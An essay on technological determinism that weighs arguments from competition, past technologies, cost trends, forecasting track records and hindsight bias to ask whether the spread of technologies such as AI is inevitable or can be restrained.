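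The last proposal is that only the path to the industrial revolution counts. Heilbroner gives determinists a serious argument for it. In a later chapter, *Technological Determinism Revisited*, he wrote that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. On this view, profit and competition make technology's course regular, so we should expect a less regular course in older societies. Maas responds by citing the historian Peter Perdue, who argued that farming societies before industry were far from static and that their slower pace makes it easier to see what a single innovation did. Maas adds that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Mining matters if cheap coal was decisive, and printing matters if the exchange of ideas was, so the proposal doesn't settle whose technologies count.

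Maas is right that a definition shouldn't decide which evidence counts, but Heilbroner's point doesn't need a definition, because capitalism could make technology more predictable even if it has no sharp beginning. The Aztecs were not capitalists, so determinists who dismiss their lack of carts on the grounds that premodern societies are a poor guide must also give little weight to their resemblances to the Spanish. Determinists do better to give up the Aztec example and rely on the force field, which requires them to explain how competition works.

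### Selection by competition

Military-economic adaptationism, Allan Dafoe's name for such an account, comes from his academic work on technological determinism. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview in February 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he started from an old argument against determinism, which is that technology only opens a door and leaves people free to stay where they are. Dafoe agrees that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything. Military and economic competition, he says, "forces us through". His argument goes roughly like this:

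1. A new technology appears, and each group can ignore it or use it as it likes.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power.
3. That group competes with the others for land, customers or capital, and begins to win.
4. The others either adopt the technology or lose resources to the group that did.
5. Groups that see this coming adopt it early, before anyone has attacked or bankrupted them.

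Eventually, nearly every group left has the technology, including those that would have preferred a world without it. The same mechanism works on firms, which risk bankruptcy rather than conquest. The historian Ian Morris applies much the same reasoning to moral values. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he thinks societies that don't adapt to new technologies risk conquest by more pragmatic neighbours.

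How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two equally rich countries both grow by 2% a year until one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 4%. After 35 years its economy is about twice as large as the other's, and after a century it is about seven times as large. If the technology raises growth only to 2.2%, the gap after a century is about 22%, and people in the country that refused may hardly notice. Barnett and colleagues therefore limit their claim to quick and overwhelming advantages. They don't count human cloning as a counterexample because they expect its benefits to take decades or centuries to appear.

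Step 5 explains how competition can matter when wars are rare. Dafoe takes an analogy from the history of aviation, in which engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aircraft after another. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival would do to them and change course beforehand. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A minister who buys a weapon out of national pride acts just like one who fears invasion, so a critic can attribute the purchase to ideology. Dafoe accepts that this is a methodological problem.

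Dafoe also limits the scale at which his theory applies. Scholars who study particular inventions tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He imagines scientists who explain waves by the wind or by stones thrown into the water, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the sea rises and falls with the moon. The colleague has found a real pattern but still has to explain its cause. Dafoe proposes that competition causes long-run trends in technology. A small group can make whatever art or machine it likes, but if it wants its way of life to last and spread, it needs resources and must compete with rivals for them. So the riders and makers who settled the shape of the bicycle could have chosen freely even if industrial societies were under strong pressure to have some kind of fast transport.

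His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan lost the technology, but its weapons did fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what his cannon could do, and promised to return with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to study Western industry. Within several decades Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

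The case fits the mechanism very well, and Dafoe chose it partly for that reason. He says most cases are less clean, because countries also copy those they admire. But the same history includes two centuries in which Japan largely did without a major military technology. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that the sea made this possible, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have done the same. If so, the theory predicts that a technology will spread quickly where rivals are close and threatening, and that elsewhere its spread can be delayed beyond the lifetimes of everyone who took part in the decision.

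Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed bans also fit Dafoe's theory, which predicts that a government will usually fail to keep others from having something they badly want. Early in the nineteenth century Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, and people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. These cases are less informative about what happens when rivals agree to a limit.

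That is the largest gap in the argument. Competition can force every country to adopt a technology even if all of them would prefer that none did, because each fears being the only one without it. No single country can then prevent the spread, but countries acting together might be able to. Step 2 also requires somebody to go first. The mechanism doesn't explain why a rival would break an agreement that it could see others keeping, or how well the others could check its compliance. Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control a technology, which is much of why the case matters.

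The pressure also varies over time. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era. When Wiblin objected that Britain hardly designs its cities for fear of a French invasion, Dafoe replied that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics. They do, but fear of falling behind is a weaker form of selection than conquest. A country that grows slowly today usually ends up poorer than its neighbours but keeps its borders and laws. Its leaders may adopt the technology to avoid this, or they may accept being poorer.

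Drago thinks that Barnett and colleagues have made their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology that arrives early, or that people could build but haven't, had no decisive advantage. The charge holds only if they judge the advantage by what happened afterwards. People can also recognise an advantage in advance, as the Japanese did when they watched Perry's ships move upwind and saw what they lacked before they had built anything. Estimates of how much a technology will add to growth or firepower can be wrong, which makes the claim testable. But Barnett and colleagues give no figure for how quick or how overwhelming an advantage has to be, so their version is hard to apply except in extreme cases.

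### Different paths to the same end

Someone can accept most of this and still think people have important choices. Keller, who replied to Barnett and colleagues in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more of a determinist than most and thinks how a society produces things largely predicts what it is like. Growing rice, for instance, takes irrigation that many households must pay for and manage together, while wheat suits family farms. But Keller objects to the image of the stream, because plenty of the world's water is not in the sea. Some is in lakes and glaciers miles above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Likewise, the Amish still farm in their own way in the United States, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

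Keller's better argument is that societies can reach the same unavoidable end in very different ways. Britain was too small to hold a distant empire forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. But the United States won its freedom rapidly, Canada and Australia drifted away slowly and peacefully, and in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A forecaster who predicted only that Britain would lose all four would have been right but would have left out what mattered most to the people living there. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in "roughly the same way" whatever it chooses, but Keller's examples are a reason to doubt that the way will be roughly the same.

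Independence is not a technology, so the comparison shows only that very different paths can lead to the same outcome. How much choice people have about a technology depends partly on what the alternatives cost. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who thought that Britain's many small local electricity systems suited the country's ideas about local democracy. Britain kept these systems for a long time, but adopted a national grid once they had become too expensive. On Dafoe's account, people can choose freely between designs that perform about equally well, and can keep a somewhat worse one for as long as they are willing and able to pay for it.

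Drago replies that people can also change what the alternatives cost. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal until governments and investors paid to develop them. He wants people to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to win because, for example, a cleaning robot can work without waiting for a person, while even a better vacuum cleaner needs someone to use it. Drago thinks workers afraid of losing their jobs will create a large market for tools that keep them competitive. He admits that such tools might lose out, as nuclear power did, if automation replaces too many workers before the tools are good enough.

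Dafoe is more cautious about steering technology. He thinks people often exaggerate how far an early choice locks in a technology, since the path taken was usually the more viable one. Anyone who wants to change the order of inventions has to find two feasible next steps, which is knowledge that would make a company rich, and then predict where each would lead. He still thinks the attempt is worth making, particularly for safety, and his best example is the seat belt. It doesn't require a combustion engine, so someone could have designed it before the first car, and drivers would not have had to wait decades for it.

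## Inferring a technology's future from past technologies

Dafoe's account explains why a technology with large advantages would spread, and a critic can check whether its conditions hold in a new case, for example whether rivals are close and threatening. The argument from past technologies requires only a record of technologies that spread and a new one that resembles them, so someone can make it without explaining why technologies spread.

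Logicians call this inference a statistical syllogism: most things of kind A have property B, this is an A, so it probably has property B. If 95% of the technologies that rewarded their adopters spread, and the new one rewards its adopters, then it has a 95% chance of spreading. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and it is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing else relevant. Most birds can fly, but someone who knows that a particular bird is a penguin should not conclude that it probably can.

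### Laplace's rule of succession

Anyone who infers a technology's future from past technologies has to turn a count, such as 20 out of 20 having spread, into a probability for the next case. Saying 100% would be rash, since a coin that has landed heads three times running can still land tails. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a more cautious formula. He assumed that every case has the same unknown chance of success, and that before seeing any cases we should treat all values of that chance, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Each success then makes the higher values more likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case is a success is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

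If s of n past technologies spread, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next one will spread at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 20 spreads in 20 cases, this is 21/22, or about 95%. For 18 in 20 it is 19/22, or about 86%, and with no cases at all it is 1/2. On the same assumptions, the probability that the next ten technologies will *all* spread after 20 spreads in 20 cases is 21/31, or about 68%, so even a perfect record of 20 is poor support for the claim that technologies always spread.

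The 95% holds only if the new case has the same chance as the old ones. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, but added that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Understanding can also lower confidence. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that expects its dinner because the farmer has fed it every day of its life. One day the farmer wrings its neck instead. The chicken counted correctly but didn't know why the farmer was feeding it.

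Differences in opposition are especially likely to matter when comparing old and new cases, because people use the argument against those who oppose a technology, yet many past technologies spread without much opposition. Suppose only three of the 20 met organised opposition and spread anyway. Applied to those three cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5, or 80%, that the next opposed technology will spread. Adding one case in which the opponents won would lower that to 4/6, or 67%.

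Twenty past technologies may also provide less evidence if they did not spread independently of one another. Railways, steamships and the telegraph spread through the same empires in the same century, partly because each was more useful alongside the others, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated technologies would be.

### Choosing the comparison cases

Philosophers use the term "reference-class problem" for the difficulty of deciding which past cases to count. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class, saw that any individual belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons has one chance of dying this year as a 60-year-old, a higher one as a smoker and a lower one as a marathon runner. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

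But narrower classes have fewer members. Suppose that all 20 technologies in a broad class spread, while only one of four spread in a class that fits the new technology more closely. Laplace's rule gives the new technology a 95% chance of spreading based on the broad class and a 33% chance (2/6) based on the narrower one. The narrower class is more relevant, but the broader one has more data, and the rule doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

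Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because the believer still has to decide which facts about the case to base the belief on. If any opinion will do so long as it is consistent with the person's other opinions, the resulting probability is no guide to what to expect. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with the deaths among smokers, runners and 60-year-olds, and correct them wherever they are off. People arguing about whether one technology will spread have no similar set of outcomes to check their predictions against.

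Debates about AI often involve what Maas, in *No True Scotland*, calls "reference class tennis", in which one person compares AI to electricity, another to social media and a third to nuclear weapons. Maas favors including a wide range of cases, even premodern ones, though he accepts that recent cases from societies like ours can be more informative. His rule makes it harder to exclude inconvenient cases but doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

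In *The Coming Wave* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most of the economy uses and which lead to further inventions. He writes that for these technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire went without printing in Turkish until 1727, Japan closed itself to most foreigners, and imperial China turned down British manufactures, but he writes that in the long run "none of it worked" as a way to refuse new technology. He thinks modern treaties do little better, since governments break the bans on chemical weapons. He allows one possible exception, nuclear weapons, but points out how hard they are to build. He concludes that the option of refusing AI, or perhaps even of slowing it down, "isn't there".

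The Ottoman example supports a weaker conclusion than this, since 1727 was more than 270 years after Gutenberg started printing. The larger problem is that a technology belongs to Suleyman's general-purpose class only if most of the economy uses it. Every member has therefore spread by definition, and the class excludes any technology that might have become general-purpose but that people rejected. Calling AI general-purpose is already a prediction that it will spread widely, and the fact that the others all spread adds no support to that prediction. Suleyman could avoid this circularity by picking features that people can see beforehand, such as usefulness in many industries, and asking how often technologies with those features went on to spread. To test this properly, he would also have to find the ones that didn't.

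Opponents of AI development can also reply that general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison even if AI is one of them. On this view, whether a technology can be restrained depends on who drives its development and why other people oppose it. Individual inventors such as Gutenberg, Alexander Graham Bell and Carl Benz drove many general-purpose technologies, and they were not working for large corporations or, as far as anyone knows, trying to win an arms race. By contrast, a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, spending billions of dollars amid rivalry between the United States and China.

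The motives for resistance also differ. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, feared for their livelihoods. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, mainly fears a future catastrophe, which makes it more like the movement against nuclear weapons. But anti-nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

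Comparing drivers and motives leads to a different list of cases, including nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, genetically modified crops, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and experiments in cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. In each case, governments, companies or universities held back in some way.

These features are relevant, but they don't all favour restraint. A few companies are easier to regulate than thousands of tinkerers, but they also have more money for lobbying. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to protect them that no government had to protect Bell. The list is also biased if people pick the cases because protesters were active in them and may have won. Such cases can refute the claim that restraint never happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

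Someone who finds both comparisons partly right can give some weight to each. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the technologies in one class spread and 30% of those in the other did. Equal weights give the new technology a 62.5% chance of spreading (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30%). Giving the first class 80% of the weight raises the estimate to 82%, and giving it 20% lowers the estimate to 43%. These estimates use the same history and differ only because of the weights. Someone who says that history gives the technology a 95% chance has put no weight on the second class and needs to justify that.

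Averaging the two frequencies is only a stopgap, because they aren't enough to work out how often technologies in both classes spread. If 19 of the 20 technologies in the first class spread and three of the ten in the second did, the overlap might contain only the second class's three successes, or only a single failure. People can improve on the average only by finding out why the technologies in each class spread or failed, which means returning to explanations like Dafoe's.

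### Trends and laws

Another way to use the past is to extend the trend of a single technology. Karl Popper gave the classic warning about this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows discoverable laws. He distinguished laws, which state what always happens under given conditions, from trends, which describe what has been happening in a particular place and period. Water always boils at 100°C at sea-level air pressure, which lets us predict the temperature at which the next kettle will boil. But a population that has grown for a thousand years may stop growing within a decade.

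Popper accepted that trends have explanations. Someone who knows which conditions keep a trend going can predict that it will continue as long as those conditions last. He complained that people who believe in laws of history forget the conditions or can't imagine them changing.

He also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. This is a good objection to detailed forecasts of inventions but a weaker one to forecasts of cost, since someone can predict that solar panels will get cheaper without knowing what their engineers will think of.

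Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far cost trends can be trusted. They begin with three sources of electricity. The price of coal, after inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A sceptic might wonder whether solar could now start to get more expensive and coal cheaper.

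They model a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Because the model uses logarithms, the drift is a steady percentage change, such as a fall of 10% a year. The shocks accumulate because next year's cost starts from where this year's ended. In the more common model, a fixed line with noise around it, a bad year has no effect on later years.

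A forecaster using this model makes errors for two reasons. Future shocks are unpredictable, and the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past years. Farmer and Lafond combine these into a formula for the expected squared error, measured against the size of the usual yearly shock:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t<sup>2</sup>/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The t term comes from the accumulating shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The t<sup>2</sup>/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well.

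For example, with five past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the formula gives 2 × (20 + 80), or 200. The typical error is the square root of that, about 14 yearly shocks. If a usual shock is 10%, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about four. With 16 past changes, the typical error falls to about seven shocks, or a factor of about two.

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household goods and foods. They kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, at rates that ranged from about 2% a year for American milk to about 39% for transistors. From every possible starting date, they estimated each trend using only six years of costs and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

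The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks tended to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress was often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this to the model, its predictions matched the actual range of errors well. More than about 11 years ahead, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this properly. Using 33 years of data, they forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

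These results are the best evidence that some things about technology are predictable. Popper was right that trends can break, and several do in these data, but the breaks were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. However, the results apply only to technologies that are already improving. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because they could not show that the costs were falling. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone looking at a technology in its first years doesn't know whether its costs will fall as the transistor's did.

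### Falling costs and adoption

Even a reliable cost curve doesn't predict that people will adopt a technology. Every series in Farmer and Lafond's data exists because people kept making the product, and extending the series into the future assumes that they will continue. In Popper's terms, continued investment is one of the conditions on which the trend depends. For example, Moore's law, about the number of transistors on a chip, lasted partly because chip firms adopted it as a target.

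In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls with the total number of units made, whatever the date. Farmer and Lafond report that Wright's rule forecasts costs about as well as extending their trend over time. The two methods are hard to tell apart because production of most of the technologies they studied grew exponentially for long periods, and under exponential growth both predict nearly the same cost curve. Their predictions would differ if production stalled. If Wright's rule is correct, a ban or boycott that cut production would also slow the fall in costs, so opponents of a technology would change the trend that others cite as evidence that its spread is inevitable.

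Adoption also doesn't always follow cost. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, yet the world burns many times as much of it. Kelly found that video calls stayed uncommon for years after they became free. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend, but as a rough exercise they extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. With 2027 only weeks away, solar power is still far below that share. For the extrapolation to hold, grids, storage, permits and finance had to keep pace with the panels.

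A determinist can fairly reply that falling costs make a technology harder to refuse. Farmer and Lafond calculated that after about 11 years, solar modules would have an even chance of undercutting a rival that started at a third of their price and did not get cheaper. Where buyers choose mostly on price, a cost forecast like that is close to a forecast of adoption. Cost forecasts are less useful for nuclear power or weapons, because governments make those decisions and often pay more, or go without, for reasons unrelated to price.

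### How well technology forecasts have done

Old forecasts test more directly whether people can tell which technologies are coming. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed, and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped little. The forecasters did significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves, which casts doubt on claims about what kind of society a new machine will produce.

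The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright later asked a panel of eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

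Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but he notes that they gave odds of up to five to one in favour to innovations on a separate "less likely" list of 25. They must therefore have thought the main 100 were more than 83% likely. By that standard they were badly overconfident, although some items were so vague that the panellists disagreed about whether they had happened.

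The results also depended on the field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Someone who expects AI to develop as forecast could cite the 80% figure, but that again means choosing a reference class, in this case computers and communication.

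Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter definition of success. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead, 47 succeeded, or 37%. Mullins could check 32 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, of which 12 succeeded. Forecasts that extended numerical trends, including trends in population, succeeded 48% of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. The 16% figure comes from a single 1964 report, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

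Like Kelly, Mullins separates the existence of a technology from its adoption. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then did not. A single accuracy rate for technology forecasts can combine both kinds, though only forecasts of adoption are relevant to whether a technology will spread.

An earlier study that Mullins worked on gives determinists more support. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but that expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. If so, experts who call a technology inevitable may well be right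 that it will arrive but wrong about when.

Military forecasts seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) calls the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 "respectably high", and an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks estimates it at about 70–80%. Armed forces may be easier to forecast because they plan decades ahead and then fund those plans. In that case the forecasts partly describe intentions, which governments can change.

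The exact percentages deserve little weight because the judges used different standards. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from such exercises, partly because forecasters often state their predictions too vaguely to judge. The studies also lack a baseline, such as a poll from 1967 showing which items on Kahn and Wiener's list already looked obvious.

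Their list still has an advantage over a list of famous technologies that spread. They wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes, so it includes the failures that histories of technology tend to leave out. Someone who uses it as a reference class would give an innovation that experts think very likely about a 45% chance of arriving, instead of 95%. But most of the failures had little to do with resistance. Nobody learned how to make people hibernate for months, for example, and shoppers didn't want the automated department stores on the list. The 45% is a good reason to doubt that a promising idea will arrive on schedule, but a much weaker reason to think that protesters can stop a machine that already works and has eager buyers.

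## Why the historical record makes spread look inevitable

Most people who argue from past technologies start with the ones they can name, such as printing, railways and the telephone, rather than with a list made in advance, like Kahn and Wiener's. These technologies are familiar because they spread. Museums and school textbooks seldom cover a machine that nobody adopted. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the record.

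Forgetting the technologies that failed to spread can greatly distort the record. Suppose people had good reason to want 100 new technologies, and 60 of them spread. If later generations remember 90% of the technologies that spread and 10% of the rest, they remember 54 successes and 4 failures. Someone who counts these will conclude that technologies spread 93% of the time (54 of 58), when the true rate is 60%.

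Collecting more cases doesn't correct for uneven memory. Suppose 600 of 1,000 technologies spread, and people remember 90% of those and 10% of the failures. They would then remember 540 successes among 580 cases, or 93%. Uneven memory multiplies the odds of spread, here by nine (90% divided by 10%), so true odds of 1.5 to 1 look like 13.5 to 1. Anyone who knew the multiplier could recover the true rate, but nobody knows it. If 90 of 100 technologies had spread, and people remembered 90% of those and half of the failures, they would remember 81 successes among 86 cases, or 94%. A record of about 93% therefore fits a true rate of 60% or of 90%.

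### Technologies that leave few traces

Matthijs Maas thinks people undercount technological restraint, meaning cases where someone delayed, limited or gave up a technology they had reason to pursue. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, he argues that people readily remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, while proposals that nobody built become "obscure footnotes". He warns that his list, which runs from radiological weapons to atomic aircraft, may be too short because it includes only publicly documented cases. Some governments and firms will have dropped a technology without leaving clear records. Other technologies are so absent today that nobody thinks to ask whether they were ever a serious option.

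The historian Benjamin Breen describes a more general version of the problem in *Why they stopped building wooden stupas*, using the example of the Kushan tower at Peshawar that lightning kept burning down. People picture the ancient world as built of stone because stone survives, although most of its buildings were wood, thatch or mud brick. Breen calls this the "wooden stupa effect". Maas applies it to technology in *No True Scotland*, arguing that a technology that leaves little behind can still have mattered a great deal in its time.

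Breen adds that importance often destroys the evidence. Lightning struck the tower because it was so high, and people burn letters and censor texts because they matter. Something similar may be true of military technology, because governments classify the projects with the highest stakes, and a secret programme that officials cancel leaves less evidence than one that produces a weapon.

Technologies that people once used widely seem rarely to disappear completely. In *Technically Lost*, Maas revisits Kevin Kelly's 2011 claim that no kind of technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. Critics proposed counterexamples such as eight-track tape players and radium suppositories, but all of them turned out to survive in some form. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who created an online tree of historical technologies, has also argued that few technologies flourished and then vanished for good.

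But critics can only propose technologies that somebody remembers. Maas compares the forgotten ones to dark matter, and he has no examples, since any technology he could name would not be forgotten. The closest case on his list is a medieval Middle Eastern printing industry that used cast tin plates from the ninth century to the fourteenth. People forgot it so completely that scholars rediscovered it only recently. Suleyman's example of the Ottomans' late start in printing looks different given that the Middle East had already had a printing industry and lost it.

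### Bias in research on how innovations spread

Research on the spread of innovations has a similar problem, which Everett Rogers called the "pro-innovation bias". In the chapter *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research* in the 1983 edition of his standard textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*, he criticized most research in the field for implying that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and that no one should alter or reject it.

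Rogers traced the bias partly to the field's history. One founding study, from 1943, followed the spread of hybrid corn, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in the study. Most later innovations had no such advantage. Agencies that promoted innovations also paid for much of the research. The bias would exist even with neutral funding, because researchers can reconstruct how fast people adopted a successful innovation but have trouble finding and interviewing people who rejected one or gave it up. Researchers who choose their own subjects also tend to pick innovations that are spreading fast, because those seem more noteworthy. By 1983 the field had produced over 3,000 publications, and Rogers thought its researchers still knew too much about successes and too little about failures.

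Economists' data have the same gap, because a technology enters them only if enough people used it for somebody to keep statistics on it. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled figures on the adoption of more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. In a study of 15 technologies, they estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. These data are good evidence of how long successful technologies take to spread, but they can't show what share of promising technologies spread at all.

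Rogers recommended studying innovations while they are still spreading. When he did so, the agency promoting the innovation used his early findings to improve its campaign, which changed the process he was trying to observe. He also suggested comparing a success with a failure among the same people, and gave the American seat belt as an example of a failure because its use had levelled off at about 20–25%. States then began to require people to wear seat belts, and about nine in ten Americans now do. A determinist can fairly say that some apparent failures are only delays, but legislators did much to end this one.

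### Creeping determinism

Knowing how a story ended changes how likely the ending seems, even to someone with a complete record. The historian R. H. Tawney complained that historians "give an appearance of inevitability to an existing order" by emphasising the forces that won. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who quotes Tawney, called this tendency "creeping determinism" and tested it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

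Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting the outcome, but each group read a different one, so three of the four reported outcomes were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each possible outcome based on the description.

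Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings had a similar effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, and in all 24 resulting comparisons, students who had read an outcome thought it more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. If the odds of a technology's spread doubled in the same way, a technology that had a 60% chance of spreading would seem afterwards to have had a 75% chance.

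Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, so the increase in their estimates fell well short of making the ending look inevitable. Part of the increase could also be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge should raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win, and Laplace's rule would raise it from 50% to 57%.

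The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version, students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Someone explaining why the telephone spread can likewise pick out the facts that favoured it and overlook others that would have seemed just as important if it had failed.

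Fischhoff next asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had read no ending. Those who knew an ending rated it 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. The third experiment bears most directly on arguments about technology, because people judge a technology's early opponents by its later success. Someone who knows that railways spread will tend to assume that this was already clear in 1830, and that anyone who fought them was foolish.

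People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked to recall their answers two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A recollection that everyone saw a technology coming is therefore weak evidence that they did. Written forecasts are better evidence, and those for the Picturephone were wrong.

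Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two replications failed. In one of them, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons.

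Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies have found the bias in many experimental and real settings. It has caused problems in patent evaluation, for example, where officials must judge whether an invention was obvious at the time. The bias is probably real, then, but Fischhoff's first experiments didn't cover judgments about technology, so the original figures are a poor guide to how strongly it affects them. The review adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but having them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might help.

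### Imagining other outcomes

One way to test whether a technology's spread was inevitable is to consider how events could have gone differently. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) examines how experts on world politics respond to such alternatives. A covering law is a general rule that explains an event as an instance of a pattern, such as the rule that competition spreads useful machines. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and liked settled explanations were more likely to deny that a past event could easily have turned out otherwise.

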